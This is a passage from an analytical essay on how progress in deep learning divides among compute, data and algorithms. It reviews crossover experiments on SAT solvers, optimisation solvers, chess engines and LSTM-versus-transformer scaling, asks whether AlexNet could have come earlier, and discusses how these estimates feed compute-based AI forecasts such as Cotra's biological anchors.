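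Starting the count at AlexNet probably lowers data's estimated share more than either of these problems does, because ImageNet already had more than a thousand pictures per category by then. Hestness and colleagues found that going from 25 pictures per category to that number takes a network from guessing to being a usable classifier. An estimate that started before ImageNet existed would have to credit data with part of that improvement.

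## Experiments that cross old and new algorithms with small and large compute

In a crossover experiment, researchers run both old and new software on both old and new machines. They need all four results to estimate how much of the improvement came from software and how much from computing power. Researchers have done this, at least in part, for logic problems, planning problems and chess, and more recently for language models, but nobody has done it for the step from the networks of the 1990s to AlexNet.

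### Logic solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports the most complete crossover experiment. A SAT solver looks for a way to set yes-or-no variables so that a long logical formula comes out true. The experiment ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

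| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Any of the three new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

In the last two rows, newer hardware alone and newer software alone each raise the number of solved problems from 87 to 124. Combining them adds another 74, twice the gain from either one alone, so new solvers and new computers complement each other. The joint effect may be even larger than the table shows, because the new solvers on the new computer solved almost all the problems. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, partly because most of the new solvers on the old computer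 beat every old solver on the new one.

The three new solvers rank in opposite order on the two machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, is the best on the new computer but solves 29 fewer problems than Glucose on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that heavy tuning for modern hardware contributed. Among the old solvers, Grasp solved only three more problems with hardware twenty years newer, while siege solved 56 more. The measured gains from better hardware and better software therefore depend on the program and the machine used, respectively.

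### Planning problems, easy and hard

Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under constraints that are linear equations or inequalities. In the mixed-integer version, some quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best commercial solvers from around 2001 with those from around 2020.

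The new programs don't run on the old 32-bit computers, so a full crossover wasn't possible and the hardware gain had to be measured separately. CPLEX 7, a solver from 2000, solved 33 linear problems 21 times as fast on average on a recent Intel processor as on an old Pentium III, with speedups ranging from 16 to 47. A second test, with a part of CPLEX that had hardly changed since 2000, gave a speedup of 20, or about half that when the processor's other cores were busy.

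Using a factor of 20 for hardware, Koch and colleagues estimated that algorithms had become about nine times as fast for linear problems and about 50 times as fast for mixed-integer ones. The total speedups are 180-fold and 1,000-fold, and on a logarithmic scale algorithms account for 42% of the first and 57% of the second.

Koch and colleagues think that these figures considerably understate the progress in algorithms. One standard collection includes 149 mixed-integer problems that no old solver could solve within 24 hours, and nobody can calculate a speed-up for a problem that the old program never finishes. They also point out that a researcher could obtain any speed-up by adding more such problems and allowing the old solvers more time. Earlier studies that they review show how much the choice of problems matters. Between 1997 and 2002, solvers became about 12 times faster on average,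 but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, which compounds to nearly 700,000-fold. The gap between 50-fold and 700,000-fold reflects the choice of problems and time limits as well as the different periods.

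Statistical fits give compute a larger share in some other fields. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) credits compute with 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. As with the ImageNet fits, the effects of computers and methods are hard to separate because both improved together.

### Chess programs written for bigger computers

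The gains on hard problems could mean that newer software is better in general, or mainly that it is better at using large machines. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which is true of chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He proposed two matches to measure how much of the progress came from better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

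In one match, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much compute the old program needs to catch up. If the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware's compute, but the old program needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute, then software improved 100-fold at the old performance level and 10,000-fold at the new one. The extra factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

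For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Michael Hippke imitated older computers by giving the chess program Stockfish 8 less time per game, and measured how much weaker it became each time he halved the time. With the compute of 1997, the program was still rated about 3,000 Elo points, compared with about 3,400 on modern hardware. A lead of 400 points means scoring about ten points in eleven games. By Hippke's account, the commercial programs of 1997 were still considerably weaker than the best human players, so much of the gain from later chess software would have been available on the machines of that time.

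In the discussion of Christiano's post, Hippke guessed that software accounted for about 70% of the progress over 25 years and hardware for 30%. He compared a gain of 700 points from eight years of Stockfish development with 375 points from faster computers. This comparison probably overstates software's share, because Stockfish's developers test each version against earlier ones, which inflates the gains. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) records that versions 3 to 13 gained 631 points in such tests but only 379 on a rating list that includes many programs. Shrinking the 700 points by the same proportion leaves about 420, which makes the split nearly even. Hippke also found that the gain from doubling compute falls from about 300 points on very weak machines to about 30 after ten more doublings.

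Programs that use neural networks complicate these experiments. One participant in the discussion noted that the Go program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while looking at only one position per move. Older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. But KataGo's weights come from a training run that would have been impractical on old machines, so counting only the compute used during play attributes to software a gain that large computers made possible. Christiano wanted to leave out opening books and endgame tables for the same reason if their makers had used more compute than earlier developers had available.

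### The trend behind the 22,000-fold estimate

For neural networks, the most detailed crossover experiments concern language models. They test an estimate by Ho and colleagues, who collected 231 usable results on three standard text collections and fitted

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $L$ is the model's cross-entropy loss, $N$ is its number of weights and $D$ is the amount of training text. $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly researchers learned to get more out of each weight and each piece of text. Under this formula, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

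The 22,000-fold gain comes from extrapolating this kind of trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, averaged over the ten best-fitting versions of the formula. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and say they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. A halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold over nine years, and the ends of its interval would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

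Their formula also assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could change over time, so that newer methods could make better use of large amounts of compute. These versions fitted almost as well, so we can't tell from the published results whether algorithms improved equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned that newer methods might help little in small models, and that some older ones might stop helping in large models.

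They estimated that the transformer alone was equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute with earlier designs, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula lowers the transformer's loss by a fixed proportion, so the estimate hardly changes with the compute budget, from 6.6 at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 7.2 at $10^{25}$, which they took as the budget of the largest models. If the real advantage grows with scale, the rest of it would be counted as an effect of publication year or compute.

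Parker Whitfill raised a different objection to this method in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* (2025), which Gundlach and colleagues cite. Developers may decide how much compute to use on a model based on how good they know their method to be. The publication date captures only part of a method's quality, so the fit can wrongly attribute the rest to compute. If developers use the most compute on their best methods, the fit will attribute some of the gain from better algorithms to compute. If a better method instead lets them use less compute, the fit will understate the effect of compute.

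### Reverting the improvements in a small model

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training models themselves. They started with a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, reverted one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalising signals before each block | Normalising after each block | 1.87× |
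| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary codes for word positions | Sinusoidal codes | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains overlap heavily. Gundlach and colleagues reverted the normalisation, position codes, units and schedule together. The figures for each change alone predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the fitted curves showed only a 1.33-fold loss. Comparing individual training runs gave 2.7-fold, so the result depends on the method of measurement even at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform even worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it.

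All the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer together gave only the 7.9-fold saving mentioned earlier. Using estimates from other people's work, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture of experts, in which only some parts of a model process each piece of text, at up to twofold. Better ways of cutting text into pieces might save about as much. Even with these, the total at small scale stays under 100-fold.

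### The transformer's lead at larger scales

They then trained both designs at many sizes, with up to 20.5 million weights for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer. Both used the same web text, and Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design. Above $10^{16}$ FLOP, the losses followed

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

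where $C$ is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the transformer reduces an LSTM's compute budget $C$:

$$f(C) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-4}\, C^{0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore makes the transformer's advantage 1.9 times as large. This is consistent with the measured gap, which grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold at a harder target. Refinements to transformers since 2017 changed the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, and switching from plain gradient descent to AdamW hardly changed it. Unlike the change of architecture, these improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

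Christiano's two ways of matching performance would give very different results here. According to the fitted curves, a transformer could match an LSTM trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP while using about 1/2,400 as much compute. An LSTM would need about 47,000 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain by the older method's budget, which gives the smaller figure of 2,400.

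Gundlach and colleagues found another improvement that depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, which became known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.1 at $10^{18}$ FLOP, 3.4 at $10^{22}$ and 18 at $10^{24}$. Someone working with little compute would have gained little from the newer rule and had little reason to look for it.

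### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

In the latest revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and extrapolated them to 2023 training budgets. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain, about half the 6,930-fold gain in their first version. Scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of about 1,270, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 2.7 is the product of an estimated twofold gain from mixture of experts and a 1.33-fold gain from the other refinements.

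A factor of 6.5 still separates 3,360 from 22,000. The difference was smaller in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, where they suggested that better data, better ways of splitting up text and many small innovations could account for it. They ran no experiments on data, but the studies of training text described earlier suggest that better data could explain a good part of the difference. The difference is also well within the uncertainty of the trend, whose central halving time implies a factor of 7,400.

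The extrapolated gain of 3,360-fold is very sensitive to the exponents. The experiments stopped at around $10^{18}$ FLOP or below, about seven orders of magnitude short of the largest models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, or about 0.0065. With the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. With the curve's coefficient held fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests, so that conclusion is much safer than the 3,360 figure.

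The LSTM probably had the worse training recipe. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, while researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers. They tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the single-layer version at every size, but they couldn't rule out that other settings would improve the LSTM's scaling. Researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Exponents also vary between studies of the same architecture. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 for transformers, against 0.093 here, a difference more than twice as large as the one between the transformer and the LSTM. They used different text and split it into tokens differently, whereas Gundlach and colleagues kept both the same for the two architectures.

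Other studies make it more plausible that the advantage of newer algorithms grows with compute. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on speech in 2021. Ho and colleagues cite this work and Karpathy's miniature transformer as evidence that older designs can be more efficient at small scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed improvements to language models and separated those that help at any scale from those that need large amounts of compute. In their own small training runs, the compute-dependent changes brought little benefit or made the models worse. They also measured a 70% saving from rotary position codes, while Gundlach and colleagues measured 44%, so such figures can vary considerably even for a single component.

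### Credit that depends on larger budgets

The fitted curves provide estimates for a crossover experiment that nobody has run. The table shows how far the predicted loss exceeds the unavoidable 1.9 for the LSTM and the transformer at two compute budgets. The budgets differ by a factor of a million, about the growth in training compute that Ho and colleagues assumed for 2014 to 2023.

| | $10^{19}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP |
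| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 2.12 | 0.84 |
| Modern transformer | 1.47 | 0.41 |

Switching from an LSTM to a transformer accounts for 22% of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, if the switch comes before the increase in compute, and 44% if it comes after. Half of the larger share therefore depends on the growth in compute. Compute's share also depends on the architecture, because a million times as much compute would have improved an LSTM less than a transformer. These percentages are as uncertain as the extrapolation behind them, but the order matters whenever the two architectures' scaling exponents differ.

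Gundlach and colleagues also calculated how much the choice of baseline can change the estimated yearly rate of algorithmic progress. They imagined a series of transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts algorithm, with training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest models. Algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a plain transformer. A formula with a yearly trend could record the 63% as algorithmic progress even though the algorithm stays the same.

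## Could it have happened earlier or without one of the three?

There is no crossover experiment for the step to AlexNet, so the best option is to remove the causes one at a time on paper. This means asking what researchers could have done with AlexNet's compute in the 1990s, with far more money in 2012, or with fast machines but without the method or the images. The hardware questions can be answered mostly with arithmetic, while the evidence on methods and data consists of dates and participants' accounts.

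### AlexNet on a supercomputer of 1997

Training one AlexNet took about $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives that figure from a count of the operations and $5.0 \times 10^{17}$ from the training time of the two cards. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* allows for more arithmetic per image and arrives at $6.5 \times 10^{17}$. At $10^{12}$ operations a second, the run would take

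$$\frac{4.7 \times 10^{17}}{10^{12}} = 4.7 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds}$$

or about five and a half days.

Machines about as fast as the hardware that trained AlexNet existed 15 years earlier. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, the fastest computer of June 1997 was ASCI Red, which Intel built for a US Department of Energy defence programme. It ran Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations, at $1.068 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second. Judging by the training time, AlexNet's two gaming cards sustained about the same speed.

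ASCI Red would have trained a network more slowly than it ran Linpack. TOP500 lists its theoretical peak as $1.453 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second, and Linpack reached 74% of that. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports that convolutional networks reach 30% to 75% of peak on a single graphics card, and less when many chips have to exchange data. OpenAI usually assumes 17% for ordinary processors like those in ASCI Red. At that rate, training AlexNet once would have taken 22 days.

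Few researchers could have used such a machine anyway. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalls that the standard machine for machine learning research in the 1990s was a workstation that performed about 10 million operations a second. The table shows how long it would have taken to train AlexNet once on different machines. The Berkeley row is calculated from the 21-day speech run, counting six operations per weight update.

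| Machine | Operations per second | Time for one AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unix workstation, mid-1990s | $10^{7}$ | 1,500 years |
| Special hardware of the Berkeley speech group, 1998 | $3.3 \times 10^{9}$ | 4.5 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997, at 17% of its peak | $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ | 22 days |
| ASCI Red, 1997, at its Linpack speed | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 5 days |
| Quad-core processor, 2012, at 17% of its peak | $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 5 months |
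| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | $10^{12}$ | 5 to 6 days |

Spreading the network over ASCI Red would have been hard. The machine had 7,264 nodes with about 170 MB of memory each, and AlexNet's 60 million weights take 240 MB at four bytes per weight, so no node could have held the whole network. Researchers would have had to split it across nodes that constantly exchanged results. OpenAI notes that even between 2012 and 2014 the infrastructure for training on many graphics cards was uncommon, and most results used one to eight. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that Google trained a network on 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and that a year later another group solved the same task with four graphics cards and two processor cores. A large cluster of ordinary processors could therefore do the work, but much less efficiently than a few graphics cards.

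The arithmetic also assumes that someone already knew which techniques to use. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the essayist gwern argues that supercomputers could have produced impressive demonstrations years earlier with the right techniques, but that nobody could find those techniques without first running many failed prototypes on the supercomputers. A hundred full-size attempts at 22 days each would have occupied ASCI Red for six years, twice as long as it was the world's fastest computer. Smaller trials, like Karpathy's with the digit reader, would have needed much less computing time, so gwern's argument is more convincing for techniques that only help in large networks.

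Researchers used far less compute than the fastest machines offered. On Epoch AI's trend line, the largest training runs had reached only about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations by 2009, and AlexNet used about 1,600 times as much. At the old pace of one doubling every 20 months, the trend would have reached AlexNet's level around 2027, or between about 2022 and 2036 given the uncertainty in the pace. The trend line misses some large runs, such as the Berkeley speech network of 1998, which took about $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations. Still, AlexNet used far more compute than was usual in the field. OpenAI thinks growth was slow before 2012 because of both the compute people could get and how much they were willing to spend on larger experiments.

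### Five billion dollars of graphics cards in 2012

A laboratory with unlimited money could have gone much further than AlexNet in 2012. Epoch AI used a simulator that models the time graphics cards lose by moving data between them. It estimated that 16 million GTX 580 cards, working at over 80% of their achievable speed, could have performed $10^{26}$ operations in three months, enough to train a language model as big as GPT-4. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion, compared with about $400 million for the roughly 20,000 newer chips in GPT-4's cluster.

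The simulated run uses about 200 million times as much compute as AlexNet. It has eight million times as many cards and runs 16 times as long, and the small remaining factor comes from the cards being busier. The simulator splits the work in three ways at once. It assigns different examples to 1,024 groups of cards, each group passes its examples through 32 stages that hold different layers, and 512 cards share the arithmetic within each stage, for a total of 16.8 million cards.

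Epoch AI took the card's speed and memory from published specifications but had to guess other inputs, which it marks as speculative. These include the share of its rated speed that a card can sustain (85%), the delay before each matrix multiplication (22.5 microseconds) and the delay on each message between cards (5 microseconds). The links between cards are about a hundred times slower than those of Nvidia's later H100 chips, so the result depends on how well the simulator handles slow connections. The $5 billion covers only the cards, and the listed inputs don't include hardware failures, which would be frequent with 16 million consumer cards.

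The simulator also assumes rules for how the dataset, the number of examples per step and the depth of the network should grow with compute. Researchers worked out such rules years after 2012. GPT-4 is also a transformer, a design from 2017, and its developers trained it on an enormous body of text. A laboratory that bought 16 million cards in 2012 would have had none of this knowledge. The simulation is therefore good evidence that chips were not the limit on large runs, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have got something useful for the money.

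The networks of 2014 allow a more realistic comparison. By OpenAI's estimates, training the most compute-intensive of Simonyan and Zisserman's very deep networks took 8.5 to 10 × $10^{18}$ operations, about 20 times as many as AlexNet, on four cards running for 15 days. Thirteen GTX 580s would have matched the rated speed of those four cards and cost about $4,000. The GTX 580's small memory would have complicated training, but the price of computing did not delay this improvement from 2012 to 2014. People first had to find out that a network that deep was worth training. Size alone did not guarantee success, as Microsoft's network of up to 120 million weights showed in the 2013 contest.

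### Which ingredient came last

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory developed the LSTM, traces most of the methods back several decades. The table combines the dates in his *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) with the dates of the hardware and the images.

| Ingredient | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Rectified linear units | 1969 |
| Backpropagation | 1970, popular from 1986 |
| Convolutional layers | 1979, trained on images by backpropagation from 1989 |
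| A forerunner of dropout | 1990 |
| Neural networks on graphics chips | 2004 |
| CUDA | late 2006 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| Record on handwritten digits for deep networks on graphics cards, without pretraining | 2010 |
| First contests won by deep convolutional networks on graphics cards | 2011 |
| Dropout in its present form | 2012 |

The ideas came first, then the chips, then the images. Whether methods were also among the last to arrive depends on how much the 2012 version of dropout mattered. Schmidhuber's group set the 2010 record on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using ordinary backpropagation on graphics cards. This is close to a test of an old method on a new machine with old data, but the group also trained on many deformed copies of the digits, and reading digits is an easy task. In August 2011 the group's convolutional network won a traffic-sign contest with what Schmidhuber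 calls the first superhuman result in such a competition.

By 2011, ImageNet had been public for two years, and at least one laboratory, Schmidhuber's, had a fast, deep convolutional network running on graphics cards. Nobody entered such a network in that year's ImageNet contest. Schmidhuber's group might have beaten the 2011 winner, though without dropout a large network would probably have overfitted. This suggests that the image recognition breakthrough could have happened about a year earlier with the data, hardware and algorithms already available. For it to happen much earlier, ImageNet would have had to be released sooner.

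Building ImageNet earlier would have been difficult. Understanding AI reports that Li first planned to hire students to check the images, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut this to two years. At the students' estimated rate, labelling only the contest's 1.2 million images would have taken about a year and a half. Finding images would also have been a problem. Li collected candidates with Google's image search, and a government laboratory with ASCI Red in 1997 would have had no similar source.

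Deep learning took over speech recognition without a new dataset. Researchers already had large collections of recordings, and the deep network on Switchboard learned from only about twice as much speech as the largest Berkeley network of 1998. Computers had improved much more over that time. In 2009, Hinton's group trained a speech network using CUDA, which Nvidia had released less than three years earlier. In speech, the chips clearly came after the data, although 1998 hardware could have trained the one-layer network that first beat a Gaussian system on Microsoft's search queries. Without ImageNet, deep learning would still have taken over speech recognition at about the same time and won narrower image contests, but in general image recognition it would have had to wait for another dataset of ImageNet's size.

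Without graphics chips, the delay would have been longer but limited. *Dive into Deep Learning* rates one GTX 580 at about eight times the speed of a quad-core processor of 2012. If processors doubled in speed every two years, a single processor would have matched AlexNet's two cards around 2020. Groups with a large cluster, like Google's, would have needed less time. Downloads of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics chips, peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, so researchers had access to the hardware for some time before most of them wanted it.

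### How participants and commentators explain it

In talks after AlexNet, Hinton named four problems with earlier neural networks: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers chose poor starting weights and the wrong kind of unit. His figure for computers fits LeCun's digit reader, since AlexNet's graphics cards were about four million times as fast as the workstation LeCun used in 1989. His figure for data is too high for the same comparison, since AlexNet's contest dataset had about 175 times as many images as LeCun's, and it is far too high for speech. Both algorithmic problems were real, but the choice of unit mattered more. Better units made AlexNet practical to train, while careful starting weights mainly replaced pretraining.

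LeCun adds a fourth factor, software. He attributes the decline of neural networks in the mid-1990s to slow computers, the small number of tasks for which large labelled datasets were worth collecting, the work of writing training software, and the reluctance of many institutions to share code. He credits the revival to better methods, larger datasets, cheap graphics chips and open-source libraries. In his view, the first three produced the record results, and the libraries let everyone else reproduce them. The Toronto team released its code, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks. Without the shared code, the breakthrough might have happened at the same time but spread more slowly.

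He also argues that hardware influenced which algorithms people thought of. Until the 1980s, neural network models used units that were either on or off, because multiplication was slow and these units needed only addition. Backpropagation needs units with a smooth range of outputs, which became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps a second. If he is right, faster computers deserve some of the credit for backpropagation, which the date of its first publication doesn't show.

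LeCun's experience shows that faster chips alone did not revive the field. In the early 1990s his colleagues at Bell Labs built a chip called ANNA that ran a convolutional network about 500 times as fast as the best workstations, with similar accuracy on digits. It came close to commercial use but lost out to software on more flexible processors. ANNA ran finished networks well but was poorly suited to developing better ones. It stored weights with only 6-bit precision, while LeCun recommends 32-bit arithmetic for research so that researchers don't mistake a rounding problem for a failed idea.

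Schmidhuber states the hardware view most strongly, in a chapter called "It's the Hardware, Stupid!". He says that the recent breakthroughs of older algorithms would have been impossible without faster computers, and that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. By that rule, it was about 10,000 times cheaper in 2010 than in 1990. Sara Hooker, then at Google, makes a related argument about the type of hardware. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices. Ordinary processors were slowed by having to move the data through a narrow channel to memory, while graphics chips, designed for games, happened to do the work well. Most specialized AI machines of the 1980s and early 1990s were designed for logic programming instead.

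Hooker goes too far when she writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", since LeCun's group did it in 1989. She is more persuasive when she says that a breakthrough needs many things to go right and fails if any one is missing, which implies that there is no good way to divide the credit between computing power, data and algorithms. She also concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her modern example is capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips. This supports the claim that hardware affects which ideas succeed, but capsule networks might have failed for other reasons.

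Fei-Fei Li stresses data. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said in an interview, and a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. Yet she describes AlexNet as the first time neural networks, big data and graphics chips came together. Karpathy (2022), in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, spreads the credit more widely. He notes that LeCun would have recognised AlexNet's architecture and training algorithm in 1989, and is inclined to credit the thousands of engineers behind faster chips, bigger hard drives, image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. He could not think of any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years.

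Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. AlexNet's win over hand-designed features fits this argument well. But convolution itself builds in an assumption about images, and the plain networks that Bachmann and colleagues trained without it remained well behind AlexNet even with 15 times the compute.

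Sutton's claim concerns the long run, and gwern explains why it was hard to see in the short run. With little compute and data, a researcher can always do better by building in knowledge, so the methods that scale best look worst. They then attract little funding, and the lack of results seems to confirm that they don't work. According to gwern, this continues until a single graphics card is enough to break records. He concludes that neural networks could not have triumphed decades earlier, and that introducing convolutions in the 1970s would have changed little. That is plausible for the 1970s but less convincing for the late 1990s, given what the Berkeley group's hardware could already have trained.

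Hinton, LeCun and Schmidhuber all worked on methods, but their accounts give hardware a large role. They have an interest in doing so, since slow computers explain why their methods went unrecognised for so long without implying that the methods were flawed. Schmidhuber acknowledges that writing the history of his own field seems to involve a conflict of interest. The accounts also come almost entirely from researchers whose approach succeeded, and someone who spent those years on support vector machines might tell the story differently.

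Statements from before 2010 are better evidence because hindsight couldn't have shaped them. Moravec's 1998 essay is the clearest example. In *2006*, a review of 75 years of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) also emphasised "dramatic hardware speedups" when looking ahead, but he discussed them alongside self-improving problem solvers, not deep networks. Gwern asks what someone in the 1990s should have looked at to foresee the breakthrough, and he can't remember seeing a single graph of how neural networks had improved over time.

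## What the division of credit changes in compute-based forecasts

In the 1990s, the price of computing was the one trend that was easy to extrapolate for predicting the breakthrough, and many forecasters still start from it. They estimate how much compute human-level AI will take, project how much developers will be able to use each year, and find the year when the available compute will exceed the amount needed. Better algorithms bring that year closer, so forecasters also have to estimate algorithmic progress, and that estimate depends on how people have divided the credit for past results.

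### From chip prices to biological anchors

Moravec's 1998 forecast extrapolated only chip prices, so it includes no estimate of algorithmic progress. His requirement of 100 million MIPS is also the speed needed to run a mind, and it leaves out the computation needed to train one.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report on when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological comparisons, called anchors, to estimate how many operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI lists the median estimate for each anchor and the weight she gave it.

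| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
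| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to a network's weights helped. It is up to about 17 minutes in the short case, 12 days in the medium case and 32 years in the long one. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

For the years after 2025, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. She capped each trend, limiting spending, for example, to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, the trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, and algorithms contribute about 30% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47%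 before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also looked at solvers for mixed-integer problems, which had improved at a similar rate, and at an older survey of six fields that suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than these sources gave. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a benchmark like ImageNet, but not for a transformative model that nobody had built. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

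Algorithmic progress was the largest source of error in Cotra's forecast. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 comparison by John Crox between the forecast and Epoch AI's later data. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra had expected 3.6-fold, a figure that probably includes the fast growth she expected before 2025. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year instead of growing by 30%, which accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Using Hernandez and Brown's rate of 68% a year unchanged would have removed less than a third of the algorithmic error. Most of that error therefore came from using image classifiers as a guide to language models.

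Alexander instead argues that the error arose because matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve, while algorithms improve faster at the frontier. The evidence from image recognition gives this little support, since Hernandez and Brown found almost the same halving time when they repeated their measurement at ResNet-50's accuracy. A more likely reason is that the estimates for language models include gains from better data and from methods that work best at large scale.

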